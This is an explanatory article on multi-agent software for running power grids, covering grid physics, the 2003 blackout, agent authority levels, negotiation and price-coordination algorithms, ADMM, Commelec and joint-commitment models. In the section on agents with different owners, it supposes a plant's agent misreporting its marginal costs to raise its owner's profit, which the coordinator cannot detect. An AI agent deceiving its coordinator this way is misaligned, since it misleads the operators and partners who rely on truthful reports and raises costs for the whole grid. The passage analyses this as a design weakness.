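# Multi-agent AI systems that jointly run power grids and other critical infrastructure

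## How a power grid is run, and what it means for agents to run it

A power grid is a network of lines, transformers and switches that carries electricity from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to consumers. The long lines run at high voltage to reduce the energy lost as heat. They meet at substations, where transformers change the voltage and switches connect or disconnect the lines. A grid company is legally responsible for running either the long-distance transmission grid or a local distribution grid.

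Much of the second-by-second control of a power grid is already automatic. Researchers and grid companies are now working on groups of software agents that would go further by spotting problems, agreeing on remedies and carrying them out together with control room staff. Whether that is a good idea depends on what running a grid requires.

### Balance, voltage and heat

Two physical facts make a power grid hard to run, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which investigated the North American blackout of 14 August 2003. First, operators cannot store electricity cheaply in large quantities, so generators must produce it at the instant it is used. Batteries have since eased this constraint but not removed it. Second, operators cannot direct electricity as they would direct water with a valve. Current spreads over every available path, and each path takes a share in inverse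 proportion to its impedance, which is its opposition to alternating current.

Frequency shows whether production matches demand. All the large generators on one grid turn in step, at 50 cycles per second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America. Frequency falls when demand exceeds production, because the generators slow down, and rises when production exceeds demand. The same imbalance changes frequency less on a bigger grid. Based on figures in *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a guide from NERC, the body that sets North American reliability standards, losing 1,000 megawatts (MW) of generation lowers frequency by about 0.048 hertz in the eastern grid and 0.168 hertz in Quebec's. The normal band in continental Europe is 0.05 hertz either side of 50. RTE (2025), the French transmission company, counted 19 events linked to frequency deviations in 2023 and 16 in 2024, up from about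 four a year from 2017 to 2022. It blames the increase on shortfalls in automatic reserves, combined with ever larger swings in cross-border trading schedules.

Several companies usually share one frequency, and each has to know its own part in an error that all of them can see. North American balancing areas compute it as the area control error (ACE), which, leaving aside small corrections, is

ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

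Here B, a negative number in MW per 0.1 hertz, is the area's obligation to support frequency. In NERC's example, an area with B = −50 has bought 300 MW but is drawing 310, and the frequency is 60.01 hertz. The trading error is −10 MW and the frequency term adds 5, so the ACE is −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more, even though the grid as a whole has slightly too much power. The area can calculate this from the meters on its own borders and the grid frequency, which is the same everywhere.

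Voltage is more local. It depends on reactive power, the energy that builds up electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and power lines. Under heavy load, reactive power travels only short distances, so each district needs its own sources. If these run short, voltage drops. The drop weakens some of the sources further, and in the worst case voltage collapses.

Finally, heat limits how much current a line can carry. Current warms the metal, which stretches, and the line sags towards whatever is below it. Most lines can carry more than their permanent rating for a limited time, and the number of minutes often determines whether a person can step in.

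### The N-1 rule and cascades

Suppose a windy district sends 300 MW to a city over two lines, and the north line has half the impedance of the south line. The north line carries 200 MW and the south line 100 MW. Each can carry 250 MW indefinitely. If the north line fails, the whole 300 MW immediately moves to the south line and exceeds its rating by 50 MW.

The N-1 rule, which exists for this situation, requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single major component. An operator (a person on duty in the control room) can comply by cutting the export to 250 MW in advance. If the south line tolerates 300 MW for twenty minutes, the operator may instead keep a remedy ready. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the rulebook for running European transmission grids, allows this as long as the remedy takes no longer than the temporary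 overload is allowed to last.

Under the regulation, each grid company keeps a list of possible losses, called contingencies, and simulates them at least every 15 minutes. The list leaves out some conceivable losses. *Innovative Integrated Congestion Management Market* (2026), a paper on how to pay for relieving overloaded lines, explains that every added contingency tends to make operation more cautious and more expensive. In broad terms, the grid is in its normal state if it is within limits now and would remain so, with the available remedies, after any listed loss. It is in the alert state if some listed loss would break a limit despite the remedies, and in the emergency state once a limit is already broken. After a real loss, North American policy in 2003 gave operators at most 30 minutes to make the grid secure against the next one.

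When these defences fail, the result can be a cascade, in which each disconnection overloads or destabilises what remains. In 2003 the first lines failed in Ohio because they touched untrimmed trees. At 16:05:57 a relay, a device that monitors a line and opens its switches, disconnected the important Sammis–Star line because of heavy load and low voltage, although the line had no fault. Relays disconnected thirteen more important lines in the same way in under five minutes. Thousands of events followed between 16:10:36 and 16:13, and much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power.

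Another Ohio line had carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal load for twenty minutes before it tripped. The relays had all worked according to their settings, but the Task Force concluded that with slower relays the overloads might have lasted from 15 minutes to an hour, possibly long enough for people to see what was happening and disconnect some customers.

### Who controls what, and how fast

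In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2022) describe daily work at RTE, their employer. Operators there are highly trained engineers who watch dozens of screens, fit planned maintenance into the running of the grid and keep power flows within limits. They look for remedies mostly by hand, choosing an action from experience, testing it in a simulator, checking the resulting flows and then trying another. They can change the connections in a substation, adjust a plant's output, cut consumption by a few per cent or use a battery. Forecasts cover the next few hours in five-minute steps. Changing connections is quick, but starting a power station can take hours, so some remedies are no longer available by the time a problem occurs. Several operators work on the same grid at once, and coordinating them is not always easy.

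Grid operators get their measurements through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which typically collects readings every two to six seconds. An energy management system, the control room's main software, uses these readings to track the grid and adjust generators. *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) traces how much of the work has moved from people to machines over the decades. Software now balances generation and reconnects many lines after brief faults. In most control rooms, people still do the planned switching, study outages, and take over in emergencies or when the automation fails.

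Responsibility is also divided geographically. In Europe, each grid company is responsible for its own area. Regional coordinators look across several areas and recommend remedies, but under the European Commission's regulation the company makes the decision. North America has a similar split between balancing authorities, which match supply and demand in their own areas, and reliability coordinators, which oversee a wider region. Relays and generator governors (automatic speed controls) respond to local measurements without instructions from an operator.

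How much a person can intervene depends mostly on how fast the control must act. The RTE presentation *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) sorts grid control into protection within milliseconds, control of small areas within seconds, and optimisation over minutes to days. NERC also gives time frames for frequency control.

| Time scale | What happens | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
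| Milliseconds | Relays disconnect faulty equipment | Choose the settings beforehand |
| Seconds to one minute | Spinning machines and governors arrest a change in frequency; area controllers correct flows | Set targets and limits beforehand |
| One to ten minutes | Software moves generators to restore frequency | Watch, and add manual corrections |
| Minutes to hours | Operators relieve congested lines and rebuild reserves | Compare remedies and choose |
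| A day or more ahead | Planners schedule outages and study contingencies | Study, consult and revise |

On timescales shorter than about a minute, people control the grid only through the settings they give its devices. This is real control, but nobody reviews the specific situation before a device acts.

### Agents, teams and authority

An agent is a program that observes part of a system, chooses actions towards a goal and exchanges messages with other programs or people. A governor is not an agent because it does not exchange messages. An agent team is several agents that share at least one goal and whose actions affect the same infrastructure. Trading programs that only compete on the same grid are not a team. The ARCHON project put cooperating agents into a Spanish control room as early as the 1990s.

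Agents differ in how they choose actions. Some follow written rules or solve an optimisation problem. RTE's NAZA controller uses model predictive control, which computes the best series of actions for a short period ahead, carries out the first part, then recomputes. Engineers can read such an agent's goal and limits in its equations, but the agent is only as good as its model of the grid.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself until high rewards become frequent. Once trained, it can respond very fast, but its policy is encoded in a large set of learned numbers, and engineers find out what it does largely by running it. Researchers also apply this approach to railways. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), a paper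 from the European project AI4REALNET, cites work in which several learning agents reroute trains in a simulator named Flatland.

An agent built on a language model reads and writes text, and can call other software such as a grid simulator. It is suited to working with procedures and logs, and to talking with operators. Its plans may read well but be physically impossible, so they need to be checked by calculation. Real systems can combine all these types of agent.

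What an agent may do is a separate matter from how it thinks. There are four authority levels:

- Advise. GridOptions supports operators in planning the next day's relief of congested lines, and *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of switching methods, describes it as the first tool of its kind in real control rooms. It lays out evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the operator.
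- Act after approval. An agent works out a switching sequence, and no switch moves until an operator confirms it.
- Act unless vetoed. An agent might announce that it will reduce a wind farm's output in ten minutes, and do so if nobody objects. Silence counts as consent here, even the silence of an operator who was busy with something else.
- Act alone within limits. NAZA controls an area of about ten substations, following targets from the layer above. *Projects for digital flexibilities to optimize the existing and future physical infrastructure* (2026) explains the purpose: by curtailing renewable output automatically, a local grid can connect more of it with less new construction.

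A level applies to an action rather than an agent, so one agent may hold several. Marot, Kelly and colleagues would generally keep human confirmation for non-trivial decisions, but drop it where the response must be fast or where an automated process keeps producing the expected result. The second reason looks weaker, because good results on ordinary days are little evidence of how the process will perform on a rare bad one. Marot, Rozier and colleagues reject a fully autonomous grid because they think only people can reasonably provide coordination, accountability and explanation today. This was the judgement of engineers at one grid company in 2022, who did not test it by experiment.

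### One overloaded line

In this version of the windy district example, a team of agents helps run the grid. Lightning strikes the north line. Relays disconnect it in a fraction of a second, and the south line picks up the full 300 MW. Within seconds, the next SCADA readings show an excess of 50 MW. A monitoring agent sends the other agents the name of the line, the size of the excess and the deadline, which is twenty minutes away.

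The battery's agent replies with an offer to absorb 12 MW for two hours. The wind farm's agent can cut output by any amount, for a price. A switching agent proposes opening a third route through the neighbouring area, which would take the whole 50 MW off the south line at almost no cost. Engineers have studied switching as a remedy for overloads since 1980, according to *Power Grid Topology Control*.

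Now the agents have to negotiate. The neighbouring area's agent simulates the switching plan and finds that, with 50 MW more, the loss of one of its transformers would overload another, so it rejects the plan. A different switching arrangement moves only 30 MW and passes the same test. The battery takes 12 of the remaining 20 MW, and the wind farm reduces its output by 8. Since those 20 MW no longer reach the city, a hydroelectric plant on the city's side has to produce 20 MW more, or the gap will use up some of the frequency reserves. One central program could also do all this. *Innovative Integrated Congestion Management Market* computes a single set of switching actions and purchased changes in output that must work in every contingency it considers.

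The battery and the wind farm may act within limits without approval, so they start at once. The switching waits for the operator, who sees the predicted flows, the option the neighbour's agent turned down and the reason, and then approves it. *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries*, a design from RTE, divides the work similarly. A local controller sends orders to the battery and the power plants every five seconds but has no forecast, while a slower scheduler above it does the N-1 analysis and prepares the battery for expected congestion.

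The district now exports 280 MW. The third route carries 30 MW and the south line carries 250 MW, exactly its rating, so the overload is gone. But a new contingency analysis shows that if the south line also fails, all 280 MW will flow onto the third route, which cannot carry that much. The operator still has to restore the north line, cut exports much further, or arm a device that disconnects the wind farms as soon as the south line trips.

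Every agent could do its part here and the team could still easily stop one step too early. So the first question is whether the evidence shows that a team keeps the whole grid safe, including the neighbour's area and the next contingency. Can an operator with twenty minutes and other work to do supervise the team effectively? Can anyone explain why it settled on 30, 12 and 8 MW, when no single agent made that choice? Can an engineer certify the team before it runs, when its behaviour arises from messages between parts that may come from different suppliers? And if the south line trips, who is responsible: the operator who confirmed the switching, the grid company, the neighbour, or the firms that built the agents?

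## How agents negotiate plans and reconcile local and global goals

The agents in the windy district divided 50 MW of relief among a switching plan, a battery and a wind farm. The battery's agent had the charge level, the wind farm's agent had its own costs, and the neighbour's agent had a model of the neighbour's transformers, but none had all the information. Such agents have to agree on how much each will do, at a reasonable cost, without their combined actions breaking a limit that each respects on its own. Engineers have several mechanisms for this. Some come with proofs, but real grids only partly meet the assumptions of those proofs.

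### Announcing tasks and collecting bids

One of the oldest mechanisms works like a call for tenders. Smith designed it in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980) for networks of computers that share a problem none of them has enough information to solve alone. He tried it in a simulation of sensor stations that map vehicle traffic over a large area.

An agent with a task to hand out becomes the task's manager and sends an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must include, and a deadline. In the windy district, the manager might ask for 20 MW less flow on the south line, accept bids only from devices on the windy side of it, and require bids within thirty seconds, each stating an amount, a duration and a price. Eligible agents rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager ranks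 the bids and awards the contract to one or more bidders. A contractor does the work, subcontracts parts of it if necessary, and reports the result. An agent can manage one contract while working on another. FIPA (2001), a standards body for software agents, later issued an experimental specification of the protocol.

Bids in Smith's system are binding, and an agent can have several open at once. A battery that offers its 12 MW to two managers may therefore win both contracts, and the second has to wait in a queue. In a computer network this causes some delay, but a manager with twenty minutes to relieve an overloaded line cannot use a battery that is busy for two hours. Smith considered letting agents refuse awards, which takes extra messages, and limiting them to one open bid, which leaves them idle until each deadline passes. A manager that receives no bids cannot tell whether the other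 agents are busy, ineligible or occupied with better tasks, so it can ask for an immediate reply giving the reason.

The protocol handles breakdowns fairly well. No single agent's failure can block all negotiation, and a manager that notices a failed contractor can announce the task again. But a contract only links a contractor to its manager, whereas under a joint commitment an agent that has to stop must also tell the rest of the team.

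Smith thought his protocol was best suited to problems that split into relatively independent subtasks and need little global information. Controlling a power grid is not such a problem, because every change in output or switching alters the flows on lines that other agents are using.

### Two correct checks and one overloaded line

Suppose a line rated for 100 MW carries 60 MW. One agent plans to shift 30 MW onto it to relieve another line, and approves the plan because the total would be only 90 MW. At the same moment, a second agent working on a different problem approves its own 30 MW shift by the same calculation. When both agents act, the line carries 120 MW, which is 20 MW above its rating.

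Both agents calculated correctly and followed the rules, but each checked its plan against a grid state that changed when the other acted. More accurate calculations would not help as long as each agent tests only its own shift.

The agents can prevent this by reserving capacity before they use it. One agent keeps an account for the line, which starts with 40 MW free. The first request takes 30 MW. A second agent also asks for 30 MW, but only 10 MW is left, so that agent has to find the other 20 MW elsewhere. The line ends up at 100 MW. First come, first served may give the capacity to the less valuable plan, so the account keeper could instead collect requests for a few seconds and rank them.

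Reserving capacity through the keeper adds a request and a reply before each action. A one-second delay hardly matters for a line that can withstand an overload for twenty minutes, but it rules the method out for relays. The agents also depend on these messages. If an agent reserves 30 MW and then crashes, the capacity stays blocked until the reservation expires. If reservations expire after a minute, a slow agent may act just after that and use capacity the keeper has already given to another agent. If the keeper fails, the safe rule is that no agent shifts anything, so the overloads elsewhere remain.

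On a real grid, the 30 MW would spread over several lines. An agent would need reservations on all of them, and the keepers would also have to allow for the flows after every listed contingency. Two agents could then each hold capacity that the other is waiting for, and both would wait forever unless the system grants either all of a plan's reservations or none. A simpler arrangement gives each agent a fixed 20 MW in advance. This stays safe even if all communication fails, but an agent that needs 30 MW gets only 20, even when the other is using nothing.

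### Coordinating by price

Reserving capacity keeps the team within a limit but does not minimise cost. In price coordination, each agent chooses its own best plan at a given price, and a coordinator adjusts the price until the agents together meet a shared requirement.

Suppose demand is 100 MW, with agent A producing x MW and agent B producing y MW. One more megawatt-hour costs 0.2x euros from A and 0.1y euros from B. These marginal costs are equal in the cheapest split, since otherwise moving some production from the more expensive plant to the cheaper one would save money. Solving 0.2x = 0.1y and x + y = 100 gives 33.3 MW for A and 66.7 MW for B, with both marginal costs at 6.67 euros per megawatt-hour.

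A central program that had both cost formulas could solve these two equations directly. The agents can also find the answer without handing the formulas over. The coordinator announces a price p, and each agent produces up to the point where its marginal cost equals p, so A offers 5p and B offers 10p. The coordinator then corrects the price:

new price = old price + step × (100 − x − y)

With a step of 0.05 euros per MW of shortfall, and a starting price of zero, the first rounds are:

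| Round | Price (€/MWh) | A (MW) | B (MW) | Shortfall (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 31.25 | 62.5 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 6.56 | 32.8 | 65.6 | 1.56 |

Each round removes three quarters of the remaining error, and the price converges to 6.67. The agents should not act too early. If they carried out the plan from round 3, the grid would be 6.25 MW short and would have to draw on its frequency reserves.

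With a step of 0.15, the price goes from 0 to 15, −3.75 and then 19.69, and the swings grow by a quarter each round. Real plants cannot produce less than zero, which would stop the swings from growing, but the price would still never settle. Both agents respond correctly to every price, but the process fails because the coordinator adjusts the price too much for a team that already responds by 15 MW for every euro.

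Each round multiplies the error by 1 − 15 × step, so the method converges for steps below 2/15, or about 0.133. If a second plant identical to B joins, the combined response rises to 25 MW per euro and the step must be below 0.08. A step of 0.1 therefore works for the original pair but fails for the three plants, although no agent has changed. Testing the agents individually or as the original pair would not reveal this failure.

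Now suppose the line from B can carry only 50 MW. A has to produce the other 50 MW, so its marginal cost rises to 10 euros per megawatt-hour while B's falls to 5. The coordinator can keep B within the limit by adding a second price, for use of the line. It raises this price while B's flow exceeds 50 MW and lowers it, though never below zero, when the line has spare capacity. The price settles at 5 euros, so B receives 10 − 5 = 5 euros per megawatt-hour and produces exactly 50 MW.

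The gap of 5 euros is the marginal value of line capacity. One more megawatt would let B replace A's most expensive megawatt and save about 5 euros in each such hour. In total, the limit raises the cost of production from 333 to 375 euros an hour. A grid company can compare these figures with the cost of a battery or a stronger line.

### ADMM: a price with a penalty for disagreement

Simple price coordination also works poorly when agents have constant marginal costs. A plant whose cost is always 5 euros per unit offers nothing at 4.99 and its full output at 5.01, so total output keeps jumping as the price adjusts. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) dampens these jumps by adding a penalty for disagreement to the price.

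Neighbouring areas typically use it to agree on values at their border, such as the voltage angles that determine the flow on a connecting line. Each agent i has its own proposal xᵢ for the shared value and its own cost function fᵢ. The common value is z, λᵢ is a price on the agent's deviation from it, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. One round has three updates:

1. xᵢ ← the value of x that minimises fᵢ(x) + λᵢ(x − z) + (ρ/2)(x − z)², within the agent's own limits
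2. z ← the average of xᵢ + λᵢ/ρ over all the agents
3. λᵢ ← λᵢ + ρ(xᵢ − z)

The agents perform the first update in parallel. If an agent's proposal is above the common value, the third update raises its penalty for deviating upwards, which pushes its next proposal down.

The example with two plants, without the line limit, shows how this works. Let the shared value be A's output, with B supplying the rest of the 100 MW. With ρ = 0.2, prices of zero and a first common value of 50 MW, the rounds are:

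| Round | A's proposal (MW) | B's proposal for A (MW) | New common value (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 66.7 | 45.8 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 41.7 |
| 3 | 35.4 | 41.7 | 38.5 |
| 4 | 35.4 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

The proposals eventually meet at 33.3 MW, and the price settles at 6.67 euros in magnitude, as before. After four rounds, the agents' proposals are only 2 MW apart but still 3 MW from the best plan, so near-agreement is weaker evidence of a good plan than it seems.

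Areas can compute the average without a central computer. In *Assessing the Impacts of Nonideal Communications on Distributed Optimal Power Flow Algorithms*, Alkhraijah, Menendez and Molzahn (2021) had each area compute it from its neighbours' messages. On five test grids with 5 to 300 nodes (points where lines, plants or consumers connect), ADMM took 33 to 130 rounds to reach agreement, and the researchers had to choose the penalty separately for different grids. A large penalty could speed up progress towards agreement at first but slow it later.

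### Commelec: small steps instead of full agreement

Agents that use ADMM exchange proposals until they agree, and only then act. Commelec, a framework from the Swiss university EPFL, instead makes a small adjustment every tenth of a second and then measures the result. Bernstein, Reyes-Chamorro and colleagues describe it in *A Composable Method for Real-Time Control of Active Distribution Networks* (2014). A grid agent represents a local grid and directs the resource agents on it, each of which represents a device such as a battery or a solar installation.

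In each cycle a resource agent sends the grid agent three things:

- The range of settings for real and reactive power that its device can accept.
- A virtual cost for each setting, which expresses a preference and has nothing to do with money. A nearly full battery gives a negative cost for discharging and a positive one for charging, without disclosing its charge level.
- A belief function, which lists everything that may actually happen if the device receives a given setting. For a battery this is close to the requested value. For solar panels it is a wide range, because clouds may pass.

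The grid agent combines these messages with its own measurements and computes new settings u from the present ones, x̂:

u = Proj[x̂ − α∇(C + J₀ + J)(x̂)]

C is the weighted sum of the virtual costs. J₀ penalises departures from the power exchange that a higher-level agent has requested, and J grows without bound as a voltage or current approaches its limit. ∇ gives the direction in which the total rises fastest, so the formula moves the settings a short distance α the opposite way. Proj then replaces the result with a nearby set of settings that is safe for every outcome in the belief functions, so the agent itself does roughly what an external guard would do. Suppose a cable can carry 100 kW, and solar panels set to 80 kW may deliver anything from 50 to 80. The grid agent can then ask a battery on the same cable for at most 20 kW, even if the panels are currently producing only 60.

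The resource agents apply their settings and confirm this in their next messages. A grid agent can also describe its whole grid to a higher-level agent as if the grid were a single device. Bernstein, Reyes-Chamorro and colleagues proved that such a hierarchy computes the same settings as a single grid agent controlling everything. The proof assumes that messages are synchronised and arrive without delay, that each lower agent has an exact electrical model of its connection to the rest, and that all agents find the true optimum and meet requests exactly. The practical version takes approximate steps instead, so the proof does not strictly apply to it. The method is designed for distribution grids that branch like a tree, where the safety check only needs to cover a few extreme cases. The windy district's looped transmission grid would need a different method. If an agent's belief function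 gives too narrow a range, the safety check may let the grid agent approve a dangerous setting.

### What the proofs cover

ADMM provably reaches the best plan when the problem is convex, meaning that the cost function is shaped like a bowl and any mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted. In a convex problem, a plan that small changes cannot improve is the best one overall. The two-plant example is convex, and so is the simplified "DC" model that Alkhraijah and colleagues used, in which flows depend linearly on voltage angles.

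The actual equations of an alternating-current grid are not convex. *Distributed Power Flow and Distributed Optimization* (2020) traces the difficulty to the constraints and reports no known guarantee that ADMM converges under them. The method can diverge even on very small grids, but researchers rarely see this happen, and engineers often use it anyway. In *Fair Coordination of Distributed Energy Resources with Volt-Var Control and PV Curtailment* (2022), a study of how to share voltage control and solar cutbacks, ADMM converged in all fifty simulated scenarios. Its final plans met the conditions for a local optimum, so a quite different plan might have been cheaper.

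Newer methods do have guarantees. Sun and Sun (2020), in *A Two-level ADMM Algorithm for AC OPF with Global Convergence Guarantees*, proved that a modified version of ADMM converges under mild assumptions and tested it on grids with up to 30,000 nodes. "Global" here means that the method converges from any starting point, but it is not guaranteed to find the cheapest plan. Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed AC Optimal Power Flow*, developed a faster method in which areas also share how sharply their costs and constraints curve. They report that ordinary ADMM typically needs thousands of rounds to reach modest accuracy on such problems.

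These guarantees assume that every message arrives on time and is correct. In the simple price example, if the coordinator always works with replies that are one round old, the largest safe step falls from 0.133 to 0.067. A step of 0.1, which converges with fresh replies, would then diverge.

Alkhraijah and colleagues tested ADMM and two related methods with imperfect messages, using the convex model so that the true optimum was known. They counted a run as successful if it came within 1 per cent of the lowest cost in at most 1,000 rounds. Small random errors did little harm, since the final mismatch grew roughly in proportion to them. Occasional large errors did much more harm. When each round had a 0.1 per cent chance of one, ADMM succeeded in only 30 per cent of the runs on a 118-node grid, and when the chance was 1 per cent it never succeeded.

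The researchers also interrupted the links between areas, with a 10 per cent chance of repair in each round, and had the agents reuse the last value they had received. ADMM's success rates were:

| Test grid | 1% chance of link failure per round | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 73 nodes | 70% | 28% |
| 118 nodes | 88% | 48% |
| 300 nodes | 99% | 95% |

The largest grid did best, so size alone does not explain the failures. A more worrying result is that the agents could agree on a plan far from the best one without any local sign of trouble. When an agent compares its proposal with an old value from its neighbour, the difference shrinks, and the agent may treat this as progress. The study measured excess cost, not overloads or blackouts, and its link failures lasted longer than the loss of a single message. Still, the results suggest that agents need to check how old their data is as well as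 how much their proposals differ.

### Agents with different owners

So far the agents have shared a goal and answered truthfully. Suppose instead that A belongs to a company that keeps its own profit, and that A's agent responds as if the plant's marginal cost were 0.3x. The price then settles at 7.50 euros, and A produces 25 MW and B 75 MW. A's hourly profit rises from 111 to 125 euros, while the total production cost rises by about 10 euros. The method converges as smoothly as before because it doesn't check whether A's responses reflect its true costs. A coordinator would need audits, market rules or enough competing plants to make the exaggeration unprofitable.

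Grid companies' interests can also conflict even when none of them misreports. Some own phase-shifting transformers, which shift power from one line to others, possibly in a neighboring country. Marinakis (2010), in *Multi-actor optimization-based coordination of interacting power flow control devices*, warns of "control fights", in which one company's adjustment changes the flows in another's area, the second responds, and the first has to adjust again.

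His remedy is a series of optimisations in which each company takes the others' current settings as given and chooses its own best settings within the limits of the whole grid. The series ends at a Nash equilibrium, where no company can improve its own result by changing its settings alone. He demonstrated this on a linearised model with 118 nodes. An equilibrium ends the conflict, but it may be worse for everyone than a plan the companies could have agreed on, and the outcome can depend on who moves first. For a related problem, in which several electricity markets schedule power over the same lines, he used a coordinator that adjusts each market's share of an overloaded line until the schedules fit.

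### Why the best joint plan is hard to find

The mechanisms above divide a known task among agents at a given moment. Planning a whole sequence of actions is harder when each agent sees only part of the grid and conditions change randomly. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) establishes how much harder such planning is.

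In one model of joint planning, several agents receive a common reward that depends on what all of them do. Each agent follows a policy that selects its next action from its observations so far. The problem is to decide whether some set of policies achieves at least a given expected reward within a limited number of steps. If a single agent sees the full state, a computer can solve this in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If a single agent sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete and probably has no polynomial-time solution. With two or more agents that each see something different, the problem is NEXP-complete. Provably, no polynomial-time method can then solve every case, and the worst cases probably need doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

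The proof uses a puzzle about covering a square with tiles that must match their neighbours. The environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its own position, and the pair loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct pattern. The agents can guarantee that they never lose a point only if they have agreed on a complete correct pattern beforehand. Finding perfect policies is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle, and the square can be exponentially larger than the description of the problem.

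This result concerns exact optimality in the worst case for agents that cannot freely pool their observations. If they could share every observation instantly and freely, they would face the easier problem of a single agent with partial information. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem also drops to NP-complete, a considerably easier class, if the agents' actions and observations do not affect one another and their observations together reveal the full state. Agents on a shared line do not meet the first condition. In practice, engineers settle for good plans over short periods or let agents learn to coordinate in a simulator, which gives up the guarantee of an optimum.

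### One central program or many agents

A central program avoids many of these difficulties. It can add up both 30 MW shifts before approving either, run the contingency analysis on the complete plan, and search for a low-cost solution without waiting for rounds of messages. *Distributed ADMM Approach for the Power Distribution Network Reconfiguration* (2024) compared central and distributed methods for choosing which switches to close in a 33-node distribution grid. On average, the central method took 8.27 seconds, while the distributed method's 33 agents used 61.3 seconds of computing time in total, or about 1.86 seconds each. Both methods always found workable plans, but the grid lost less energy under the central method's plans.

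Supporters of distributed methods point first to their speed on large grids. Dai and colleagues split test grids with more than 9,000 nodes into 40 regions and compared their method with a leading central solver. Their method was at least twice as fast in over 60 per cent of the cases. On the largest grid, with about 193,000 nodes, it took 37 seconds, while the central solver took 178. On one heavily loaded grid, the central solver failed to converge. The central solver was faster in some cases, and Dai and colleagues expect it to keep an advantage where many connections link the regions.

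All of this ran on one workstation with 48 processor cores, and one process acted as coordinator. The result is good evidence for dividing up the calculation, but weaker evidence for spreading independent agents across a country, since a grid company could run the same divided calculation in its own control centre. There is a stronger reason to use local agents in Commelec, which has to respond to passing clouds within a fraction of a second.

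Privacy is another reason to distribute the work, because agents can exchange prices and border values while keeping their cost formulas and grid models to themselves. But the exchanges still reveal some information. In the price example, anyone who sees B offer 50 MW at 5 euros and 62.5 MW at 6.25 can work out its cost line. Agents can hide such details by adding random noise. However, *A Review of Scalable and Privacy-Preserving Multi-Agent Frameworks for Distributed Energy Resources* (2024) lists a proof that a method cannot both converge exactly and satisfy differential privacy, a strict standard that limits how much any one participant's data can affect what others see.

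The argument from robustness is also mixed. If one agent fails, the others can carry on, and Dai and colleagues argue that a local agent could take over from a failed coordinator. But they also list lost messages, irregular delays and agents that drop out among the unsolved problems. A central computer is a single point of failure, but grid companies can duplicate it. A distributed team depends on many links and may not detect when one of them delivers old data.

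Marinakis gives perhaps the strongest reason for distributed planning, which is that grid companies can have different aims, such as larger reactive reserves in one area and lower losses in another. Even a central plan that lowers the total cost may leave one country worse off, and companies may refuse to hand over their data or their authority to decide. Some form of negotiation is hard to avoid when ownership is divided. The case for negotiation is much weaker within one company's grid, where a central planner with fast local agents beneath it looks like the better starting point.

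## What shared responsibility means between agents and people

Calling the agents in the windy district jointly responsible for the plan they settled on can mean at least three things. It can mean that they have duties under the plan. The battery's agent, for example, has committed to absorbing 12 MW and to telling the others if it has to stop. It can also mean that they helped cause the outcome, as the battery's agent did when those 12 MW helped bring the south line back to its rating. Finally, it can mean that they are answerable, so they must explain a failure, put it right and perhaps accept a penalty. A program can have duties and cause things, but it is far from clear that it can be answerable.

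### A duty to the rest of the team

Jennings (1992), in *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments*, developed a model of the duty for managing an electricity grid, called Joint Responsibility. He had earlier tested simpler cooperating agents on fault diagnosis for a grid in northern Spain, as part of the ARCHON project, and they handled unexpected events badly. Jennings's *Coordination Through Joint Intentions in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems* lists the failures. Agents kept pursuing a goal after one of them had found it obsolete. They dropped requested tasks to do more urgent work without telling the requester, and they waited for results from tasks that others had abandoned.

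The model extends a theory of joint commitment by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. In their theory, agents are jointly committed to a goal when they mutually believe that nobody has reached it and that each of them wants to reach it. The commitment lasts until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing. An agent that privately discovers one of these things must tell the others rather than simply stop.

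Jennings thought that a shared goal was not enough. A government and a central bank may both want lower inflation, and each may know that the other does, but they do not act jointly if they can never agree on how to achieve it. He therefore added a commitment to a common plan, and set four conditions for starting joint work:

1. At least one agent recognises that the problem needs several agents.
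2. It finds others that are able and willing to contribute. Holding back can count as a contribution, as when the neighbour's agent postpones work on a transformer that the plan relies on.
3. They agree to work under a common plan, although they may fill in its details later.
4. They agree to follow the same code of conduct until the work ends.

The code defines when an agent may give up. Most of the examples below come from Jennings's fault diagnosis team, in which one agent monitors the grid, another works out which area is blacked out, and a third identifies the faulty equipment.

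| Commitment | Ground for dropping it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The team has achieved it | An agent has identified the faulty equipment |
| Goal | The team can never achieve it | Too few alarm messages arrive for a diagnosis |
| Goal | The reason for it has gone | The fault turns out to have been momentary |
| Plan | The result of a step is already available | Another program has already mapped the blackout |
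| Plan | The plan will not produce the result | The grid has changed so much that the agents' models are wrong |
| Plan | An agent cannot carry out a step | The monitoring agent no longer receives data |
| Plan | An agent has not carried out a step as agreed | An urgent task delays the map of the blackout |

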